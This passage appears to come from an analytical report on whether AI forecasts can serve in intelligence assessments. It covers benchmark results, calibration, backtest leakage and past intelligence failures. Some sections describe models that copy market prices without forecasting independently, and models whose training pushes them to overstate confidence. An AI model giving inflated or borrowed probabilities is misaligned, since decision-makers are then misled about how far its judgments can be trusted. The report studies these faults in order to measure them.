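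The agency extended the percentages to all major judgments in one series of reports that July. The practice continued until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years or more. Two of the main supporters of percentages left office during 1977, which Marchio counts among the most important reasons the practice ended. In interviews that year, 97 producers and readers of intelligence showed little demand for numbers, although they admitted that words like "probably" didn't mean the same to everyone. Some analysts had complained of false precision. Another analyst, Don Mathis, told Marchio that percentages hadn't always worked well because some analysts lacked training and the agency didn't consistently track whether its judgments were accurate.

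Mathis's explanation suggests that scoring forecasts is a better answer to the worry about false precision than avoiding numbers. A scored record can show whether "55%" is too precise, as the tournament data did for human forecasters. That data doesn't establish whether AI forecasts on such questions are good enough to justify that precision, but rounding them before anyone has checked would make it harder to find out.

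An agency can record a number without printing it, as the Canadian analysts showed, and an AI system could record one with no extra work for the analyst. Judging by Kennedy's experience, though, it seems better to print both the word and the number for key judgments. "Unlikely (about 30%)" is only two words longer than "unlikely", and readers are much less likely to take it to mean 50%.

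## How well calibrated AI forecasts are on questions like these

Printing "about 30%" beside "unlikely" helps a minister only if the 30% is sound. Agencies have not published scored records of their own models, so the evidence comes from public contests in which AI systems and people forecast elections, wars, prices and football matches. The best AI systems in these contests now forecast about as accurately as the best people. These results don't yet show whether events that a system gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, or whether the system would do as well on an agency's own questions.

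### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems new questions about future events every two weeks, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling templates from public statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over roughly the past year. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and public prediction markets. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

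Entrants answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked came from the company Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It splits each question into smaller ones, retrieves recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

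"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether its data could rule out equal accuracy, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. A p-value of 0.15 means that if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. That is too often to rule out equality, but a modest real gap could also produce these results. The institute concluded that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

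Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company that sells superforecasters' services, criticized how the comparison tested the human forecasters. The superforecasters had made their predictions once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise them. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The comparison also depends on extrapolation. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the institute had to link them through other models that had answered some of each one's questions. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

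The company also complained that few of the questions resemble what decision-makers ask. The institute's two examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both can be forecast from sports or climate statistics. The India–Pakistan question is different, but the objection is fair for intelligence work, where the important questions often concern new situations with little data.

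Even the published scores need to be read carefully. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly put the superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where higher is better. By August they were behind, at 75.6 to 76.6. Most of that change was a drop in the superforecasters' score, although they had made no new forecasts. The institute ties its index to the average difficulty of all the questions, and the questions had become harder.

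### Forecasts that follow the market price

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, entrants see the market price before they answer a market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 largely copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Copying works because prices are usually good forecasts, but it shows little about how well the model would forecast without them.

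In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts to check how many entrants improved on the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because the price they had seen was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also failed to beat the older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the market.

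The result most relevant to intelligence assessments comes from ForecastBench's own test models, which answer the same questions with and without the market price. Converted to Brier scores, Dominus's figures are about 0.24 without the price and 0.10 with it. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and submitting the price unchanged scores about 0.085. But these models had no web search, so the experiment overstates how hard forecasting is for a model that drafts from a large file of reports.

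*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, at five points in each market's life. The models forecast with and without web search, and weren't shown the market price. With search, all ten did worse than the market on political questions. The best model's Brier score was about 38% higher than the market's, and the worst model's was roughly double. Search made political forecasts worse for seven of the ten. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, but with search its score was 48% higher than the market's. There were only 30 political markets and the results have no confidence intervals, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, they suggest that giving a model more documents won't necessarily improve its forecasts.

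In the same study, four of the models beat the market just after it opened, when few people had traded, and seven beat it when the price was near 50%. These results are more encouraging for agencies, because an analyst with a new question and no informed crowd to consult is in a similar position.

A model's forecasts can also add information to a market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. But combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so the system was not only copying prices. However, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared four AI systems with a simple rule that used no AI, only the market price if there was one and the base rate otherwise.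 Only Murphy's own system was significantly better than the rule overall.

Withholding the market price from a model doesn't guarantee an independent forecast if the model can look the price up. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanation of one forecast stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". People can sometimes forecast better than the market. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the market. But the races took place on one night and depended partly on the same national mood, so this is only limited evidence.

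Most intelligence questions have no market price for a model to copy, but it may copy the agency's earlier assessments instead. Governments usually survive from one month to the next, so a model that repeats last month's judgment that a government's survival is "likely" will usually look accurate, but it would give no warning when the government was about to fall.

### Bots against professionals

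The forecasting website Metaculus deals with copying more directly in its tournaments by hiding the human forecasts from the AI entrants, which it calls bots. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with those of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
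|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

Metaculus saw no sign in mid-2025 that the bots were catching up with the professionals, but by the following spring they nearly had. Good Judgment's July 2026 reply still cited the professionals' large lead in these tournaments, even though that lead had gone by then.

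The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its interval extends to a professional lead of nearly five points. The professionals also looked stronger individually that season, when nine of the ten beat every bot, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did so in the summer.

These results come from the best specialised systems. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots instead of the top ten, the score fell to −12.08. Metaculus built its own bots by giving a standard model a news service and a fixed prompt, and none of them reached the top ten in the spring. An agency that puts a general-purpose model into its word processor should expect results closer to those of the Metaculus bots. But the gap may not last long. The writer Scott Alexander, who discussed the field with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates in *The AI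 Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models are only about six months behind the specialised ones.

It isn't settled why the bots improved so quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, now thinks judgment matters less than it seemed, having doubted a year earlier that models could compete. People often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI agent can look up base rates for nearly every step. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Intelligence agencies would value that ability, whatever they think of the agent's probabilities.

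The spring questions were mostly about the next few months, and typical topics were Tesla's deliveries and a possible stock-market listing by OpenAI. The bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers but lost on yes-or-no questions, which most key judgments resemble. Metaculus warns that these groups of questions are too small to support firm conclusions.

### Accurate systems can still be badly calibrated

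An agency that publishes "80%" needs to know how often the system's 80% forecasts come true, and none of the rankings above measures this. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The calibration part of the Brier score is similar but squares the gaps. An expected calibration error of 0.10 means that the stated probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average.

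*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports the calibration of four AI agents that forecast matches before they took place. All four were underconfident, meaning the results they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted.

| Agent | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.068 |
| Grok | 0.097 |
| ChatGPT | 0.111 |
| Claude | 0.116 |

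Gemini was the best calibrated on its top picks but had the worst Brier score, so an agency that chose a system by either measure alone could choose badly. Luck may also explain part of the underconfidence, because favourites won more often in this tournament than the betting odds implied.

Other tests show the opposite error. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and solved 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. The model still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. Because its forecasts had some discrimination but very poor calibration, a correction fitted to its past errors would have helped a great deal.

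Calibration also varies by model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions rather than forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence closely matched how often it was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a smaller model, and its confidence had little relation to its accuracy. An agency might be tempted to use a small model like this for thousands of routine drafts because it costs less to run.

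There is much less evidence on geopolitics. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without a search tool or the market price. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only a little better than the 0.216 from always stating the base rate. Only 34 of these questions were about geopolitics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them, and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

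A few confident misses can greatly change a score based on 34 questions, so the newer model's score doesn't show that it is much worse at geopolitics. A calibration curve would be even less reliable, because ten probability bands would contain three or four questions each, and one unexpected coup could shift a band by 25 or 30 percentage points. The Canadian analysts' record, by comparison, had 1,514 scored forecasts.

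Models were underconfident about football and far too confident about mathematics. Li and colleagues cite an earlier test in which leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. Because the direction of the error varies, Mandel and Barnes's advice that other agencies study their own forecasts before adopting a correction applies to AI models too.

### What later training does to a model's probabilities

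A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that the training penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This scoring rule is proper, like the Brier score, so the model does best by giving each word a probability equal to its true frequency in the text. But the rule scores the model against text, not against events in the world. If most commentators wrongly expected a war, the model learns that "war" is a probable next word.

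Developers then train the model further by having it write whole answers and reinforcing the ones that human raters or automatic checks score highly. This can damage calibration even if every check is accurate.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence gives A a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance. The model writes A with probability q. Under the logarithmic rule, its average score would be

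0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.7. Now suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing A every time, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The model's probability for its own words no longer indicates how likely the answer is to be true.

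A stated probability such as "80%" is part of the text a model writes, so it can be inaccurate even when the rest of the answer is correct. Training that rewards a model only for whether its answer is right doesn't penalise it for writing "95%" when "70%" would be accurate. If raters also prefer confident answers, the model will learn to overstate its confidence, though it may learn to hedge if they prefer caution.

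Alur and colleagues found that the models they used hedged, and think this probably comes from training on human ratings. In their example, a model forecasts 60% when the true chance is 85%. They corrected this by raising the odds to a power, using a formula closely related to the one that sharpened the Canadian forecasts. Murphy tried the same kind of correction on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no clear overall gain.

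A correction that suits one forecast can ruin another. Turning 60% into 85% takes a power of about 4.3, but the same power turns 80% into about 99.7%. An agency should therefore fit the formula to many forecasts across the whole range, never to a few striking examples of caution.

Search and long reasoning may add errors, so a system that reads more reports before it answers is not necessarily better calibrated. Lee and colleagues cite research in which tools distorted models' confidence and longer reasoning made calibration worse. De Neufville also finds that forecasting agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

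### The prose and the number on request

Forecasting contests score the numerical probability that a model gives when asked for one, but an assessment usually contains a sentence such as "we judge that the government will likely survive", which the model produces by a quite different procedure.

Metaculus tells the model in its own bots' prompt that it is a professional forecaster, and gives it the exact rule for resolving the question. Before stating a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could come about. Metaculus also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

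A model that drafts an assessment may do none of this. It writes "likely" in the middle of an argument, where the word has to fit the surrounding sentences and the usual style of such documents. Raters who judged similar prose in training could have rewarded a confident tone without considering what probability it implied. And if someone asks for a number after the model has written two pages on why the government will survive, those pages are part of the input and may raise the number.

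The draft could therefore contain "very likely", which means 80–95% on the American scale, while the same model answers 65% when given a separate forecasting prompt. This gap adds to the differences in how models and people translate probability words. A good record in forecasting contests supports only the 65%, because the contests didn't test the procedure that produced "very likely".

Chance also affects the probability in a single draft. Alur and colleagues found individual runs so unstable that they had to combine several to get good forecasts. In Murphy's tests, repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same market question had a typical standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Requiring the model to keep structured notes of its evidence and current estimate cut this to three. With the larger spread, two drafts produced on the same morning from the same reports could easily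 differ by ten points, and the minister would see only one of them.

### How a backtest leaks the answer

An agency that wants a track record quickly could backtest the model instead of waiting for new events. It could give the model old reports, ask it to forecast what happened next, and score a thousand answers in a day. The difficulty is keeping the outcomes from the model.

The most obvious leak is the training data. Nobody can usefully test a current model on whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, because that data includes the answer. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite research in which models given that instruction did not forecast as if they had never been trained on those events.

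Testing a model on recent events is safer only if the tester knows when its training data ends. Li and colleagues treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as new to the Claude models, but they list January 2026 as the end of the training data for one of those models, Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 could therefore have learned the outcomes of some events it was asked to forecast. Its score was close to the base rate's, so it probably gained little.

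Search tools are another source of leaks. A search engine may return an article that is dated before the event but was updated afterwards. Murphy limited searches and statistical tools by date, had a second model screen the search results, and blocked websites that publish the answers. A later check still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results.

Even at that rate, the risk adds up because an agent may read many results for each question. If it reads 40 and the leaks are independent, there is about a 45% chance that at least one contains later information. Most such leaks probably don't reveal the outcome. But if a model with a real Brier score of 0.20 finds the answer to one question in ten and scores zero on those, its overall score falls to 0.18. That improvement is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

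The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Someone who writes a test question today about whether a certain colonel would seize power in 2025 has probably heard of him because he led a coup. A model could score well by assuming that any obscure colonel named in a question did seize power. Using only questions that analysts wrote before the outcome was known would avoid this.

The reliable alternative is to have the model forecast events that haven't happened yet, store its answers and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench, Metaculus and the World Cup study all did this. An agency could do the same with a new model for several months before using its probabilities in any assessment.

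### What changes in intelligence work

Of these differences, researchers have best measured the effect of the missing market price. They have tested the others only partly or, in the contests described here, not at all.

The contests don't test how well entrants handle secret or deceptive sources. Entrants mostly read news and official statistics, and few people have a reason to plant false stories for a forecasting bot, whereas foreign governments may gain from misleading an intelligence agency. Suppose a model starts with a 20% probability of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. It then reads three reports, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming. If the reports are independent, the odds become 8 to 4, or 67%. If all three repeat one informant, they count as one report, and the probability rises only to 33%. If the other side planted the story and would have done so whether or not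 it planned to attack, the probability should stay at 20%. Good calibration on public questions doesn't show that a model can tell these cases apart.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tests models on a conflict that began after their training data ended, so they cannot remember the outcome. It also describes earlier research in which models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. That would be a serious fault in a warning office, where the latest report may matter more than all the earlier ones.

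Conditional forecasts are common in intelligence and made up 15% of the judgments in the Canadian study. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. A new test is under way. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

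The difference in time horizon between the contests and intelligence forecasts may matter less than it seems to. The markets that Lee and colleagues used were open for a median of 89 days, and the Metaculus questions resolved within months, but 96% of the Canadian intelligence forecasts also looked less than a year ahead. The contests provide little evidence about a judgment on where China's navy will be in 2035, but a large share of ordinary intelligence forecasts cover periods much closer to those in the contests.

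Forecasts of rare events are harder to check, because even perfect records provide evidence about them slowly. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of a coup in each of 50 countries, and one coup happens. If the 2% is accurate and the countries are independent, the chance of seeing exactly one coup is 37%. If the true risk is 5%, the chance is still 20%. The result therefore favours 2% over 5% by less than two to one, although a minister might plan very differently for the two risks.

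An AI that matches the best human forecasters can also be wrong on the same questions they are. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, but repeated underestimates suggest that both groups relied on a past rate of progress that no longer applied.

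## What inquiries into intelligence failures show that a score would miss

Some of the worst intelligence failures begin before anyone writes down a probability, when an agency is choosing its questions and establishing many of the facts itself. An auditor who looked only at scored forecasts would miss these failures. Forecasting contests involve little of this work, because they give entrants the questions and the facts behind them are mostly public.

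### Iraq, 2002: more certainty than the evidence allowed

In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate saying that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, had resumed making chemical weapons, and was developing drones that would probably carry biological agents. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no revived nuclear programme, no mobile biological plants and no substantial chemical stockpile. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry ordered by President George W. Bush, says these assessments were all wrong. The commission's letter to the president called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments (WMD Commission, 2005).

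The estimate gave no percentages. The agencies attached "moderate confidence" to the nuclear judgment, but this was a rating of the evidence, not the likelihood, so an auditor would have to guess the probability. The guess would greatly affect the score, because a false claim has a Brier score of 0.81 if the auditor assumes 90% and 0.36 if the auditor assumes 60%.

Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the judgment less certain but would not have reversed it, which amounts to saying that the agencies should have been closer to 60% than to 90%. *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) points out that the mistaken belief was plausible. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes from inspectors before, and was enduring ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he had disarmed.

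If the evidence supported a 60% probability that the weapons existed, an analyst who wrote 90% would still score better the six times in ten that they did exist (0.01 rather than 0.16, where lower is better). When the weapons did not exist, the analyst would score worse by 0.45. On average the exaggeration worsens the score by only 0.09 per judgment, so it takes many judgments to detect, and a single disaster is poor evidence of how much the analyst exaggerated.

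Several false claims in one estimate may come from a single error. If four independent claims each had a 90% chance of being true, all four would be false only once in 10,000 times. But if all four depended on the assumption that Saddam had kept his weapons programmes, they would all be false about one time in ten. The average score when all four are false is 0.81 in both cases, but when the claims share an assumption, that result is hardly stronger evidence of overconfidence than a single false claim.

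The Senate's intelligence committee found a related fault called "layering", in which the agencies built new assessments on old ones without carrying over the uncertainty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. If an argument has three steps, each 80% likely to be right if the previous one is, the conclusion has a 51% chance of being right. But an analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will write 80%. An AI model that drafts from an archive of old assessments could easily make the same mistake if the archive didn't keep a probability beside each judgment.

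#### Reviewing the estimate without the answer

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence deliberately left accuracy out of its first review, the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Its staff, many of them former analysts, tried to ignore what investigators had learned after the war until they had finished analysing the pre-war material. They read tens of thousands of pages, interviewed more than 200 people and asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the estimate. According to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the committee concluded that the main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it.

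That finding would stand even if American troops had found a warehouse full of nerve gas, because the estimate would still have been overstated. It also came sooner than the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's comparison of the estimate with the facts, *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), which appeared nearly four years after the estimate. An agency would probably have replaced an AI model several times by then.

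The best example of the faulty reasoning concerns aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. But they had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove, because they took even contradictory facts as support.

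This is an error in probability as well as in logic. If Iraq's explanation made a nuclear programme more likely, then the lack of any explanation should have made one less likely, which the analysts are unlikely to have accepted. An auditor can test a model for the same error by recording the probability it gives for a programme based on the rest of the file, then adding Iraq's explanation in one run and a note that Iraq had refused to explain in another. If the probability rises in both runs, the model is counting either response as evidence of a programme.

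The Commission also found faults in the sources. Almost all the information on the mobile biological plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The estimate also included material from a second source whom the agencies already knew to be a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed his report, and no general rule required it to recall reports from discredited sources. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities would not have fixed these faults.

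Inquiries have their own weakness because they begin with a failure. Jervis complained that the official reports on Iraq tended to infer bad reasoning from a bad result, and didn't check whether analysts had reasoned the same way when they were right. The Commission partly answers this. It accepted that suspecting Iraq was reasonable and that only a few Iraqis knew the truth, but said that the agencies "should have been less wrong" and franker about how little they knew. It stressed faults that analysts could have found at the time.

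#### What earlier scores would have shown

The agencies had already been wrong about Iraq in the other direction. In November 1990 they thought Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. An auditor who averaged the two errors might have found little bias. The order of the errors is more informative, because the first strongly influenced later assessments.

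The British inquiry's report, Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), describes a similar tendency to overreact to previous errors, with the risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom. The government's public dossier of September 2002 did leave out warnings about the limits of the intelligence, which the Joint Intelligence Committee had included in its assessments for ministers. The dossier therefore made stronger claims than the assessments, and an auditor should score them separately.

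Butler treated the failings as collective. He said he hoped that John Scarlett, who had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, would not give up his next post as head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service. This approach fits an error that many offices made together, though it may not satisfy people who want a named person to answer for an assessment.

### 7 October 2023: a question that got no probability

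On 7 October 2023, thousands of Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Summaries of the Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, describe a years-long belief that Hamas had no interest in a full-scale war and that Israel would get enough warning if this changed. Military intelligence had expected, at worst, a ground attack through eight points on the border, according to an official who briefed reporters, but Hamas used more than sixty routes.

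The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan, code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. Officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas had rehearsed something very similar, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

A good calibration record could have made this worse. Suppose that at the start of every month from June 2021, a model assigned a 95% probability to Hamas not starting a war with Israel that month. It would have been right for 28 months and wrong in October 2023. Its Brier score would be about 0.03, and the outcome it rated 95% likely would have happened 97% of the time, so it would look almost perfectly calibrated even after the attack. Its discrimination would be zero because it gave the same probability every month, but an auditor would also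 have seen zero before the attack, when there were no wars to distinguish from the quiet months.

The Brier score also gives each forecast equal weight. The miss in October counts as one of 29, although it mattered more than the other 28 together. An auditor could weight forecasts by importance, but would have to set the weights beforehand, and an office that dismisses the threat of invasion is unlikely to give that forecast much weight.

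Officers concentrated on whether Hamas wanted a war. They gave too little attention to what Hamas could do if they were wrong, and to how long the troops on the border could hold out. The 1962 estimate on Cuba at least considered whether the Soviets would put missiles there before judging it unlikely. Even a low probability for an attack based on the Jericho Wall plan might have been useful. If the chance were only 2% a month, it would reach about 22% over a year, and a commander who heard that figure might well have moved troops to the border. A score would miss this omission because only forecasts that someone has made can be scored.

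The right question is easy to choose in hindsight. Agencies collect many hostile plans, most of which come to nothing, so nobody can fairly blame them for not analysing every one. But this plan came from Hamas's own files, and Hamas was practising parts of it. An agency could require a probability for any captured plan that would overwhelm existing defences if it worked. This would take an analyst a few hours per plan.

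An AI model could save analysts work by turning captured plans and reports of exercises into hundreds of dated questions, such as whether Hamas would practise breaching the fence at more than ten points before the end of August. Someone would still have to choose the dozen that a commander has time to read. If the model ranked the questions after learning from an archive in which everyone assumed that Hamas wanted quiet, it might put the important one near the bottom.

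Appointing an official sceptic isn't enough either. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate office after the surprise attack of 1973, but that office didn't prevent the surprise attack of 2023. Whoever chooses the questions also needs the authority to make the responsible office answer them.

An auditor can at least measure how much the score misses. At the end of each year, people outside the agency could list the ten events that mattered most to the government, and the auditor could count how many had a probability on file beforehand. If only three did, readers should know that the agency's score leaves out the other seven.

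The military's inquiries were limited because the military was investigating itself and did not examine political leaders' decisions. In 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged some of the inquiries inadequate. Still, deciding that senior officers were responsible did not require a Brier score. The head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, both resigned over the failure.

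### Abbottabad, 2011: one fact and several probabilities

In the spring of 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Analysts had traced one of his couriers there and had watched a man walk in the courtyard without ever leaving the compound, but nobody had identified the man.

President Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that the man in the Abbottabad compound was Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA team was 95% sure, many others were around 80%, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, was at 60%, and some sceptics were at 40% or lower. Obama concluded that the odds were even and ordered the raid, which found bin Laden there.

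| Estimate | Score, since bin Laden was there | Score if he had been elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The team leader has the best score in the table, but one success is weak evidence of whose judgment was better. If the right reading of the evidence was either 95% or 40%, and both seemed equally plausible beforehand, finding bin Laden makes the odds about 2.4 to 1 in favour of 95%. There is still about a 30% chance that 40% was the sounder estimate and the team leader was lucky.

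Morell told Obama that the advisers had the same information. He thought that recent successes against al-Qaeda had made some officers more confident, and that living through the Iraq failure had made others more cautious. He also said that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. If he was right, the agencies' correct judgment rested on a weaker case than their mistaken one, which is a good reason not to judge a method by its most famous result.

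In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser criticised how the officials handled these numbers. Calling the decision a coin toss ignored that most of the estimates were above 50%. They also argued that advisers should state separately how likely something is and how much new intelligence might change that estimate. The second judgement mattered in practice because Obama could have waited for more information, at the risk that bin Laden would leave or learn that the Americans had found him.

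An auditor with only this case can still record each adviser's estimate privately, before the advisers hear each other's, and add it to that person's record. The auditor can also ask which piece of evidence the advisers disagree about. If one thinks the courier still works for bin Laden and another thinks he has retired, an agency may be able to investigate that directly.

The auditor can also check whether the disagreement mattered to the decision. If raiding the wrong house would do half as much harm as finding bin Laden would do good, a raid makes sense at any probability above one third, and every estimate in the table supports it. If the harm would be twice the benefit, the probability has to exceed two thirds, and the advisers who estimated 60% and 40% should oppose the raid. If a government can agree on the threshold, it can tell whether it needs a better estimate.

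An agency could do the same with several AI models, or several runs of one model. But four models given the same file and trained on much the same text aren't independent, so if all four give 95%, they could be making the same mistake. A spread from 40% to 95% may be more useful because it gives the analyst a reason to look for the cause.

This case also illustrates a problem with scoring estimates of hidden facts. The advisers' estimates could be checked because Obama acted on them. If he had decided against the raid and bin Laden had moved away, they might never have learned whether he had been there. Governments act more often on high probabilities than on low ones, so an agency will tend to learn much more about its false alarms than about the targets it wrongly dismissed.

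### The Chinese ship, 2026: a false fact in a familiar format

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air. Lillis and Cohen disclosed the episode in September, citing four people familiar with it.

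*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026) adds that officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the planned operation, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

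This differs from the Iraqi and Pakistani cases because the analyst made a false factual claim that they could have checked. Misreading a cargo list is a mistake whatever probability the analyst attaches, whereas a sound forecast can fail through bad luck. Readers who reason well from the false claim will reach a false conclusion with great confidence, and their reasoning won't reveal the error.

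A calibration score wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions about cargo with 95% confidence each time, and 190 of its answers are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but ten of its answers are wrong, and any of those could send an armed team to the wrong ship. A commander can use its record to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

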